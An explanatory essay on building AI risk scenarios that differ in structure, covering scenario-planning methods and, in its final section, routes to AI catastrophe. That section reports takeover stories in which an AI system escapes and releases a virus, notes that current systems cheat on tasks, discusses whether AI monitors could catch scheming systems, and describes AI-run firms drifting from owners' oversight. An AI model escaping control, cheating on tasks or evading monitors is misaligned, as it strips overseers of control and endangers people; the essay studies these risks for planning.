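# Building different AI risk scenarios and using several independent models to find shared blind spots

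## What is a risk scenario, and why are low, medium and high versions not enough?

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the present could lead to a particular future. A risk scenario is one that leads to harm, such as criminals using an AI system to attack a power grid or a system escaping its developers' control. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios because nobody can reliably predict how AI will develop, and a plan made for one expected future may fail in another. A common shortcut is to write low, medium and high versions of one picture of the future. This is quick and sometimes good enough, but for AI it can leave out the futures a planner most needs to think about.

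### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can prove it right or wrong. A scenario may come with a probability, but many writers refuse to give one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's set of five futures for British policymakers, puts likelihoods outside its scope. The glossary of the Openmod Initiative, a community of energy modellers, lists a strict and a loose use of the word "scenario". In the strict use, a scenario is a plausible description of the future that rests on consistent assumptions about its driving forces. In the loose use, it is a dataset, and changing any number in it makes a new scenario. Low, medium and high versions are scenarios mainly in the loose sense.

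A forecasting model is an explicit set of assumptions and rules that turns inputs into an estimate of future AI progress. A risk model does the same for harm. (Language models such as Claude and GPT are AI systems, not models in this sense.) Either kind of model can be wrong in its numbers or in its form. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the modeller takes as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which causes and relations the model should contain. *The state of macro-energy systems research* classes the cost of a solar panel as a parameter and the mathematical form of people's preferences as structure.

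Some parameters exist only within one model structure. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* considers how illness rises with exposure to pollution. One modeller draws a straight line from zero, while another draws a line that starts only above some threshold. The height of the threshold is a parameter that only the second model has. The first modeller can vary the slope of the line but will never test whether small doses do any harm.

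So the two kinds of doubt need different tests. According to *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for health researchers, the test for parameters is to run one model over a range of values, and the test for structure is to compare models built differently. Low, medium and high versions are the first test. Comparing models has a limit of its own, the shared blind spot: an error or omission common to all the models or scenarios in use, which comparing them cannot reveal. If five forecasting models all assume that the supply of chips keeps growing, their agreement is no evidence about chips. (How much several models gain over one depends on how far they err together.)

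### From Kahn to Shell

The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began scenario planning in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, gave the classic description of a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) as a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Kahn wrote that analysts use scenarios to break "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the year 2000 as a continuation of 1965, and not to predict. He also conceded that scenarios may help little or not at all with possibilities they leave out.

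Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up Kahn's approach, but their first attempts disappointed them. Wack (1985), the economist who ran the work, describes these attempts in *Scenarios*. At Shell's French company, the planners combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios didn't help with any decision. The planners then wrote four scenarios for the whole group. In one, existing trends continued; in another, the oil-producing governments tripled their tax take; in a third, economic growth halved; and in the last, demand moved towards coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but top management still could do nothing with them.

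All four scenarios also had the producing governments raising their take in 1975, when the Teheran price agreement was due for renegotiation, but the oil shock came in autumn 1973. Comparing the scenarios could not have exposed the wrong date, because all four contained it.

Wack's team got further by asking what each party to the oil trade wanted. They sorted the producing countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income usefully, and found none that ranked high on both. A country like Saudi Arabia had the oil but no good reason to pump as much as Western consumers would want, because inflation would erode money in the bank but not the value of oil in the ground. The team concluded that a disruption was coming. The 1972 scenarios therefore fell into two families, one in which supply broke down and one in which it did not. The scenarios without a breakdown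 required three very unlikely conditions at once: huge finds in every oil region, producers happy to exhaust their reserves, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity.

These scenarios differed in their causes and prepared at least some managers for what came. But the disruption still came in 1975 in the supply family of scenarios, and Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios before the next round in 1973. He used the term "first-generation" for the earlier kind of scenario, which only gives a possible oil price, such as $20 or $40 a barrel.

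### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate AI research capacity, the amount of research AI systems can do, eight years from now. The analyst sets today's capacity at 1 and, unsure of the growth rate, tries multiplying it by 1.5, 2 and 3 each year. The results after eight years are about 26, 256 and 6,561. The highest estimate is about 256 times the lowest, so the range seems wide enough to cover the analyst's uncertainty.

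All three versions use the same equation, though: dx/dt = gx, where x is capacity and t is time in years. Capacity always grows in proportion to its size, and only the growth rate g changes, from 0.41 to 0.69 to 1.10.

We can also keep the middle version's starting growth rate of 0.69 and change the form of the equation. Capacity might run into a limit at 10, such as a shortage of data or computing power. The standard equation is then dx/dt = 0.77x(1 − x/10), where 0.77 makes the curve start at the same pace as the middle version. Growth slows as x nears 10, and capacity never passes it. Or AI systems might improve AI research so much that capacity speeds up its own growth, as in dx/dt = 0.69x². Doubling capacity then doubles the proportional growth rate, and the solution, x = 1/(1 − 0.69t), goes to infinity after about 1.45 years.

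| Path | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (×1.5 a year) | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 26 |
| Middle (×2 a year) | 1.19 | 2.0 | 16 | 256 |
| High (×3 a year) | 1.32 | 3.0 | 81 | 6,561 |
| Ceiling of 10 | 1.19 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| Self-accelerating | 1.21 | 3.2 | infinite since month 17 | – |

No choice of g reproduces either of the last two rows, because with any positive g the first equation eventually passes 10 and is finite at every date. An analyst can match a single point, since growth of 1.33 times a year also gives 9.8 in year eight. But that path starts far too slowly, and it reaches 13 a year later and is still climbing. The ceiling path can also mislead, because it runs between the low and middle versions for five years, which seems to confirm the range, and then falls below the low version.

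*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) analyses the general family of equations dA/dt = kA^r, in which A grows exponentially when r is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is greater than 1. Ord treats that date as a sign that something the equation omits must take over before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous example from 1960, when three scientists fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper was written a month before that date and notes that the population was still finite.

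"Explosive growth" covers several scenarios that differ in how growth accelerates, and a planner who wants time to react should care which one is meant. Ord shows that growth following dA/dt = A log(A) eventually outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Li and colleagues prove that in their feedback models, a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, also prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time.

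Early data would not show the analyst which scenario is right. After three months the middle, ceiling and self-accelerating paths stand at 1.19, 1.19 and 1.21, too close for any real measurement to separate. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. Unlike any real observer, this one sees every improvement the moment it arrives. If each improvement adds 10 per cent, and using a central estimate from earlier work for the strength of the feedback, their formula gives roughly 29 improvements at a 5 per cent error rate. By then capability has risen about fifteenfold.

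Analysts of real AI data already face this choice. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task AI systems can complete on their own, and has fitted an exponential curve to the results, which rises ever faster. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same data, finds that it fits better than the other forms tried within its own framework, and projects a plateau in the near future. That plateau now looks doubtful. Li and colleagues cite a September 2026 result in which OpenAI's AI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which suggests that progress has not stalled. But METR times software tasks, not mathematics, and in February a good fit to past data could not have shown which curve was right.

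### What else the three versions do

When a report gives low, medium and high versions of a scenario, readers take the middle one for the forecast. Demographers have seen this happen for decades with population projections. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) describes how the central scenario gradually turned from a hypothetical calculation into a prediction, while forecasters complained that users ignored the other two. Some users have little choice. *Subnational population forecasts* (Wilson and Shalley, 2019) reports a survey of Australians who work with such figures. Nine in ten wanted information about uncertainty, but participants in follow-up discussions said that governments wanted plans built on one set of numbers. The IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines* sets out four storylines, which underlie a generation of climate research. The number was chosen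 partly so that there would be no middle one.

A middle estimate is an especially poor guide when growth compounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that under exponential or faster growth, margins of error widen so quickly that the mean or median may be of little use for decisions. In the worked example, the middle answer is 256, which is wrong by a factor of 26 if there is a ceiling and meaningless if growth feeds on itself.

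The low and high versions assume that everything moves together, which few readers notice. The US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050 gave a range of 26 per cent either side of the middle for the working-age population and 27 per cent for the elderly population, but only 3 per cent for the ratio between the two, which matters for pensions. As the National Research Council points out, the 3 per cent range can be right only if the errors in the two groups rise and fall almost in step, and apparently no one had checked. An AI scenario that puts fast progress, wide adoption and great harm into a single "high" version makes the same assumption.

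Scenarios with similar rates of AI progress can carry different risks. AI progress slows in two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios. In one, security measures contain most harms. In the other, powerful systems are openly available and many harms are hard to contain. A planner who labelled both "low" because progress slows would miss a serious risk.

Finally, versions of one scenario share the same causes, actors and omissions. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes two sets of AI scenarios that each vary a single factor. The economist Anton Korinek considered business as usual, artificial general intelligence in about twenty years, and artificial general intelligence in about five. Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic answers to how hard it is to make AI safe. Such a set can help one organisation settle one question, but it cannot show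 how the answers to different questions interact. Convergence Analysis notes, for example, that if safety proves easy, an early arrival might even be preferable to a late one. The OECD's four trajectories of AI progress likewise start from a single dimension, the pace of advance.

### When the habit is adequate

Low, medium and high versions are enough when the structure is well tested and only the numbers are in doubt. National population over the next 25 years nearly meets this condition. People enter a population by birth or migration and leave it by death or migration, and most of the women who will have children in that period are already alive, so errors compound very little. Even so, the range between the United Nations' high and low projections for world regions five years ahead contained the true figure less than a fifth of the time. Those ranges, which had no stated probability,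 were too narrow, and better numbers can fix that.

Varying only the growth rate can also be enough in a field with no settled structure, if the horizon is short. Over three months, the choice between the middle, ceiling and self-accelerating equations hardly changes the answer. Over eight years, that choice affects the answer far more than the growth rate does.

### What makes a good scenario, and a good set

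*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the criteria that scenario planners commonly apply. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, whether or not it is likely. It should be consistent. In the paper's simplified version of the Shell case, an oil embargo needs a united cartel, so a scenario in which the cartel splits but the embargo continues contradicts itself. It should also be relevant to a decision somebody faces and challenge what that person expects.

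The scenarios in a set also have to differ in structure, rather than being variations on one base case. Low, medium and high versions can each pass all four tests for a single scenario and still fail to meet this condition as a set. A better set for the worked example would include the middle path, the ceiling and the self-acceleration, with a reason for each. It would still have blind spots, because all three equations treat research capacity as one quantity that no government restricts and no war interrupts. To address these, a planner has to add an actor or a cause, since a fourth curve of the same sort would not help.

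It is hard to make scenarios both plausible and challenging. Wack thought surprise-free futures rarely happen, but he kept one in his set of scenarios because managers would reject the whole exercise if none of the scenarios reflected their own outlook. Kahn valued plausibility too, but he was more worried about relying on it too heavily. He warned against keeping only the most plausible cases, since many events seem natural now only because they happened.

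## How are scenarios built so that they differ in kind?

A set of scenarios that differ in kind starts from a list of critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose future state is unknown. Many AI scenarios vary only one. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they typically differ in whether takeoff is slow, with progress that outsiders can observe as it happens, or fast, with jumps too quick for them to follow. Choosing among combinations of uncertainties is harder than adding more uncertainties, because there are soon too many combinations to write up and every way of choosing leaves some out.

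The future of AI is uncertain in at least three ways. Progress may stall, continue or accelerate. Either a few organisations or many may control the most capable systems. Safety research, which aims to keep those systems under control, may succeed or fail.

### Two axes, four stories

In a typical workshop, a small group of experts lists the forces that could shape the future and picks two that seem important and uncertain. The group draws them as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. If it picked control and safety from the list above, the four stories would be about a few organisations with safe systems, a few with unsafe ones, many with safe ones and many with unsafe ones.

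A two-by-two grid takes little work to build, and its four scenarios are easy to remember. It also makes the group think about combinations it would otherwise skip, such as a world where many organisations have powerful systems and all goes well. A grid can be larger. Convergence Analysis gets nine scenarios by crossing Korinek's three arrival times for artificial general intelligence with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty.

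The method misses any factor the group leaves off the axes. In the example, each author still has to assume some speed of progress, and probably does so without saying it. A group that chose progress and safety as its axes would write four different stories. The choice is usually much wider, since a list of 14 uncertainties gives 91 possible pairs of axes. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for, and that the evidence that scenario planning corrects people's biases is mixed. Shell's unhelpful French scenarios also came from two axes that looked sensible.

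Sometimes an axis describes a result instead of a cause. *How superintelligence affects human health* uses two dimensions: how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) dominates humans, and how it affects population health. The second is the outcome a health planner wants to predict. Scenarios at the bad end of that axis are bad for health by definition, so the grid can sort harms but doesn't show what would cause them.

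### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis builds scenarios from all the uncertainties. The analyst lists the possible states of each uncertainty, forms every combination that takes one state from each, and removes the combinations that contradict themselves. For example, three states of progress, two of control and two of safety give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations before any are removed.

Suppose the analyst decides that progress cannot accelerate while many organisations share the frontier, because acceleration would take more computing power than most of them could buy. That removes two combinations, one where safety work succeeds and one where it fails. The remaining ten are still too many to plan with, so the analyst picks four. Any two of these must differ in at least two respects, so that none is a near copy of another.

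| Progress | Few, safety succeeds | Few, safety fails | Many, safety succeeds | Many, safety fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | possible | possible | **chosen** | possible |
| Continues | **chosen** | possible | possible | **chosen** |
| Accelerates | possible | **chosen** | excluded | excluded |

This set has four scenarios. A few companies might keep advancing with their systems under control, or they might race ahead and lose control of them. Progress might instead stall, letting many organisations catch up and giving safety researchers time. In the fourth scenario, many organisations might advance steadily without anyone making the systems safe.

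This rule allows at most four scenarios, because two in the same column differ only in progress, so each column can supply just one. It also allows only one scenario with acceleration, because the two that remain possible differ only in whether safety work succeeds. A planner may well consider that the most important difference in the table. Since the rule counts all differences equally, it would be reasonable to break it here and keep both scenarios.

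The exclusion matters even more, because it cuts the number of sets of four that satisfy the rule from 18 to six. It is an assumption about the world, although it looks like a point of logic, and it fails if somebody finds an algorithm that gets far more out of computers that many organisations already own. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) lists that possibility among the things that could speed AI up, and one of its four final scenarios is a widely distributed, unexpected takeoff. Once an analyst excludes a combination, it is missing from every set built on the table, so comparing those sets cannot recover it.

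Analysts can grade how consistent two states are instead of ruling yes or no. For *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines what human technology might look like in the far future, researchers used arguments from a language model to score each pair of states from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept the pairs that scored 2 or 3, which left three viable scenarios for the economy, politics and society. The choice of cut-off also matters, because keeping pairs with low consistency might have left more scenarios.

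Checking pairs also misses contradictions among three things at once. The world's chip factories might be able to supply a doubling of data centres in any two of America, China and Europe, but not in all three, so every pair would pass the check even though the full scenario is impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar complaint from sceptics, that an AI scenario told as a chain of events can be implausible even if each step is plausible. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only about a third.

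The example needs 16 pair checks, which a group can do in a meeting, but larger tables become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis reports that Hua and Belfield ended up with 486 combinations when they studied whether EU competition law could cope with different AI futures. They assessed each variable separately rather than the combinations, and so lost most of the benefit of combining variables. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used morphological analysis alongside rounds of expert consultation and did not claim that others could replicate its method.

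### Cross-impact balances

A plain consistency check shows whether two states can coexist. It doesn't show whether one would push the other out. Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, start from those pushes. Experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other uncertainties, commonly from −3 to +3. A group might give these scores to the three AI uncertainties:

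| Influence of | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates | Few | Many | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | | | | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Progress continues | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress accelerates | | | | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Few control the frontier | −1 | 0 | +1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Many control the frontier | +1 | 0 | −1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Safety work succeeds | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
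| Safety work fails | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. The total for state b is the sum of C(a→b), the score for the influence of state a on state b, over the scenario's states for the other uncertainties. The scenario is consistent if, for every uncertainty, the scenario's state has a total at least as high as each alternative.

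One scenario combines accelerating progress, control by a few and failing safety work. Acceleration gives +2 to control by a few and −2 to control by many, so control passes the consistency check. Safety also passes, because failure totals +2 − 1 = +1 and success totals −2 + 1 = −1. But progress fails the check, because stalling totals −1 + 2 = +1 and accelerating totals +1 − 1 = 0, so the scenario is inconsistent. Stalling scores higher because the group believes that safety failures would lead to accidents and restrictions, which would halt progress.

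Only two of the 12 combinations pass: continued progress with few in control and successful safety work, and a stall with many in control and failed safety work. Neither includes acceleration, although nobody scored it as impossible. The method can therefore reveal consequences of a group's beliefs that the group didn't notice, which is its main advantage over checking pairs.

The scoring rule keeps only combinations that sustain themselves, though, which is a drawback for risk work. A burst of acceleration that ends in disaster after eighteen months doesn't sustain itself, so the rule discards it, even though it may be the scenario a planner most needs. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the group scored the push from failed safety work toward a stall at +1 instead of +2, stalling and accelerating would tie at 0 and the scenario would pass. An analyst should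 at least vary the scores to see which scenarios appear or disappear.

### Clustering expert judgements

Kilian and two colleagues, all at the US National Intelligence University, tried to use survey data to choose their scenarios. They split the future of high-level AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, rivalry between states and the kind of organisation that develops such AI first. The paper counts 47 possible conditions across these dimensions, but the numbers per dimension that it multiplies to get 15,116,544 combinations add up to 46. Respondents from AI companies, universities, risk research and online forums rated how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have. The researchers got 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which people found harder to judge.

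The researchers then averaged the ratings of every two conditions, which after some weeding left 1,120 pairs. They ran an algorithm called k-means, which puts each item into the group whose average is closest to it. The user tells k-means how many groups to make. With four, the researchers got these scenarios:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI stays weak and widely available, and misuse such as cyberattacks is the main danger.
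- *Accelerating Change*: technology giants in several countries consolidate power faster than institutions can adapt.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: advanced capability arises unexpectedly from many interacting systems.
- *Emergence*: a secretive programme in an Asian country sets off a fast takeoff during an arms race.

These scenarios differ in kind. Clustering also produced combinations that people rarely write down. In *Accelerating Change*, for instance, safety standards improve despite a hostile international climate.

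But averaging the ratings does not give the probability that the conditions occur together. The paper's example pairs human-level AI (likelihood 0.51) with a competitive takeoff (0.55) and gives the pair 0.53. As a probability, that is impossible, because the probability of both cannot exceed 0.51, the probability of the less likely one. Respondents rated each condition independently, so their answers contain no direct information about which conditions belong together. The paper also reports correlations between the ratings, but these show which scores move together, not which developments would cause one another.

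Because k-means grouped the pairs by the size of their scores, the scenarios also run broadly from lowest impact to highest. They therefore partly reproduce the low-to-high ranking that such a large table was supposed to replace. Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert forecasts and are only as good as those forecasts. The forecasts date from 2022, when the respondents thought that AI able to do most human cognitive work was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years.

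### Scenario discovery

The methods so far build the futures first and then test a plan against them. Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation set out in 2010, works in the opposite order. The analyst runs a simulation thousands of times with different inputs, marks the runs in which a policy fails, and uses an algorithm to look for a simple description of the inputs those runs share. That description becomes the scenario. Analysts use scenario discovery in robust decision making, a method for finding policies that do acceptably well across many futures.

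Two numbers measure how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failing runs that the description captures. Density is the share of captured runs that fail.

Suppose AI capability doubles between zero and two times a year, and a government takes between zero and four years to respond to a warning. Its policy fails if capability doubles more than three times before the response. If every value in both ranges is equally likely, about 2,570 of 10,000 runs fail. The description "more than one doubling a year and more than two years to respond" fits 2,500 runs, of which about 2,230 fail. It therefore includes 87 per cent of all failures (its coverage), and 89 per cent of the runs it fits are failures (its density). A stricter description, with more than one and a half doublings a year and the same minimum delay, has a density of 100 per cent but a coverage of only 49 per cent. The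 looser description seems the better scenario here, because it includes most of the failures and is still short enough to state in one sentence.

Neither input looks alarming alone, because fast progress is fine if the government responds within a year, and a three-year delay is fine if progress is slow. Workshop participants might have chosen one of the two as an axis and never thought of the other, but examining the failures identifies both.

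The method can find only failures that the simulation can produce. In this simulation, nobody steals an AI system or releases it to the public, so no number of runs will produce a failure of that sort. A description with 100 per cent coverage would capture every failure in the simulation but could still omit most of the ways the policy could fail in the world. The method also needs a simulation worth running thousands of times, which is hard to build when people disagree about which causes belong in it.

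### Polyscene and its back-test

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce end states, but the analyst still has to work out which events could lead to them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for those events. The analyst writes down which events can happen, what each requires and changes, and what every actor wants. The program then searches all chains of events up to a fixed length, called the budget, and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

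In the paper's version of the Shell case, the outcome depends on whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out. If each chain can have at most three events, 14 chains are possible, including the one in which nothing happens, and two of them qualify as scenarios. In the first, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the second, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. A war with a divided cartel takes four events, so the three-event limit excludes it.

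The program also discards a chain as implausible unless each move serves the actor's aims, responds to a move against that actor, or prepares for a later move that does either. The researchers note that if the analyst had forgotten to list the embargo among the cartel's aims, the program would have rejected the oil crisis.

A back-test of the program started from 1 January 2021 and covered possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. With 65 types of event and a budget of five, the program returned eight scenarios in about eight seconds. Together, these scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine and Russia and the United States, had not. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace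 had gone to war.

Much of the program's success came from its starting position, which already showed which countries were on bad terms at the end of 2020. The researchers took that position mostly from a week of news data. It had Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, Russia as tense with the same three countries, and China as tense with the United States. The other eight pairs were neutral. All five of the program's wars were among the seven hostile or tense pairs. Somebody who picked five of all 15 pairs at random would include the three real wars about one time in 45, but somebody who picked five of those seven would include them two times in seven.

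The hand-written rules had more influence on the results. Under these rules, countries with no ties or earlier dealings cannot coerce each other, and a war must follow a build-up of forces. Hand-kept tables list each country's allies and the countries it can strike, as well as the states that want to overturn the existing order. The news data stop before 2021, but the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules in 2026, knowing which countries had since fought. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a standalone test, which seems right. The stories are less accurate than the outcomes. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia.

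A second back-test, on shipping routes, shows the limits of such a search more clearly. The Suez set included the blockage of March 2021, but the researchers had used it to set the program's thresholds, so they don't count it. The set also included the outcome that began in December 2023, when container lines avoided the Red Sea even though the canal was open. The program reached that outcome through an accident in the canal, but the real cause was attacks on ships. On the Panama route, the program had the lines sail around South America after a blockage. The actual disruption was a drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. Rail transport was not on the list of events.

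The set missed production stoppages, the consequence a manufacturer would have cared about most. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts or materials were late. In Polyscene, a plant stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on its stock, which is already more than five events. Raising the budget to seven events still added no new outcome for Suez. The program counts a late delivery as one event however late it is, so it can't show a plant stopping because of a single very long delay, as a real plant could.

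The war rules follow a standard catalogue of political events. For shipping, the researchers had to assemble 17 types of event from several sources, which they found much harder. An analyst of AI risk would probably have no standard catalogue either, and would have to think of each kind of accident, theft or policy change before the program could use it.

### Attacking an assumption directly

A planner can also challenge a single assumption instead of working through combinations. One way is to reverse it. The morphological table relied on the assumption that acceleration and a widely shared frontier exclude each other, so the planner supposes that both have happened and looks for an explanation. Thieves might have copied the leading system, a company might have published it, or a better algorithm might have made existing computers sufficient. If any of these is credible, the planner must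 drop the exclusion. Reversal takes only an afternoon, but it works only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. Shell's planners could have caught their mistaken 1975 date this way if anyone had written it down as an assumption.

Another way is to start from a failure and reason backwards. The planner supposes that an AI-assisted attack has shut down a power grid, then works out what must have been true just before: someone wanted to do it, had a capable enough system, got past its safeguards, and found the grid open to attack. The planner then works backwards from each of those conditions in the same way. This tends to bring in causes that nobody would put on an axis, such as a utility that postponed a software update. However, planners can't use this method for failures that no one can name, and hindsight makes any single route look more inevitable than it was.

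In a role-play, other people challenge the planner's assumptions. The players of Intelligence Rising act as leaders of governments and AI companies in an imagined race to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports tests of the game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In a written scenario, the analyst decides what state a rival government is in, but in the game a player who wants to win runs that government and may do something the designers never considered.

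Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They report that races between AI developers are destabilising, that cooperation between countries is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that company and national interests are hard to align. The games are useful for generating scenarios, but their results are weak evidence about the world because the players know it's a game and the designers decided what players would gain by racing. A pattern that recurs in many games may come from the rules as much as from how leaders behave.

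### Cost, reach and the people in the room

| Method | Main cost | What it can reach | Where it depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | One workshop | Four stories about two uncertainties | Choice of axes, and everything off them |
| Morphological analysis | A check of every pair of states | Every combination of the listed states | The list, the exclusions and the final pick |
| Cross-impact balances | A score for every influence, in both directions | Combinations that hold themselves in place | Every score |
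| Clustering | A large survey | Groups of similarly rated conditions | The respondents and the number of groups |
| Scenario discovery | A simulation and thousands of runs | Conditions for failure within the simulation | The simulation and the definition of failure |
| Polyscene | Hand-written events, rules and aims | Every outcome within the budget | The events, the aims and the budget |
| Reversal and backward reasoning | A meeting | One assumption or failure at a time | Someone has to name it |
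| Role-play | Players, facilitators and repeated games | Moves that the designers didn't foresee | The players, the facilitators and the rules |

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys a wider range of tools, from novels to expert surveys, and finds that none is best overall. In-depth methods cover few questions and exclude most people, while methods that bring in many perspectives take a lot of time and skilled facilitation. Avin also warns that when governments gather expert evidence, the results depend heavily on which experts take part, and that such exercises tend to avoid the most contested subjects. For AI, those may be the subjects that most need scenarios.

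Spending more on computing extends a method's reach much more than it reduces its dependence on people. The two axes people choose in a workshop are easy to see, but a reader of Polyscene's eight war scenarios would have to go through 65 event types and several tables to find the equivalent human choices, which shape the results just as much.

A small team could start with a morphological table, write down the reason for each exclusion, and ask people outside the team to reverse the exclusions. This would take a few meetings. The table would include combinations that a two-axis grid leaves out, and the outside review would show the team's most consequential assumptions to people who might not share them. Adding a more elaborate method helps less if the same team supplies its scores, events or rules.

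## By what different routes could AI cause a catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk describe at least five routes to catastrophe. An AI system might take over. People might gradually lose influence, or many competing systems might produce an outcome nobody chose. Someone might use AI to cause mass harm, or a small group might use it to seize power. Because the causes differ, a safeguard against one route may do nothing about another. Some writers instead expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and focus on more familiar harms.

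### Takeover by a misaligned system

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a survey of the case for AI risk, says that takeover by such systems appears to be the most discussed extinction scenario. This scenario requires AI systems with goals, enough of an advantage over people to take control, and a conflict between those goals and what people want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) describes the systems more exactly, as ones that make and carry out plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy and persuasion.

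Versions of this account differ in pace. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one system escapes, releases a virus, and gains computing power from people desperate for a cure. In *AI 2027*, each system helps build a less trustworthy successor. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) finds the chain of systems more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability.

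Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, still thinks this route is fairly unlikely. Today's systems misread instructions, cheat on tasks and ignore common sense, but their failures are usually related to the task. They generally don't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. If that holds, one AI system can monitor another, and adding monitors catches more failures, which would not be true if the monitors shared a hidden aim. Barak offers this as an impression, not a proven result, and does not rule out that more capable systems will start to scheme.

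### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system plotting it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work. In the United States, labour has earned about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their wages and then much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as oil-rich states already show. Automating the police and the army also removes the officers who might have refused an order.

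The obvious remedies can move the problem to another part of society. If the state shares out the profits from AI, people keep an income but come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them. A booming economy could also make their loss of influence hard to see.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it, so society slides into disaster without serious opposition. Barak expects voters to force a response to widespread economic pain for as long as democracy survives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competitors to displace the companies and countries that resist. Much therefore depends on whether elections can still constrain a state that no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes. Oil states, which rely less on taxing their citizens,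 are suggestive evidence at best, because they still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

Competition plays an even larger part in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that manages staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The outcome is the same in a second version, where software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, where banks automate instead of being left behind. Fixing or shutting down one company's system would not stop the process, which Critch compares to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one person wanders off.

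Competition could help explain why companies run by AI would destroy the air their own shareholders breathe. Boards may tell their AI systems to stop checking in with them because rival boards have done so, and each company then drifts a little further from what its owners want. But the companies in Critch's story also run on opaque objectives left over from training, so the story includes some misalignment of individual systems and does not show that competition alone would be enough.

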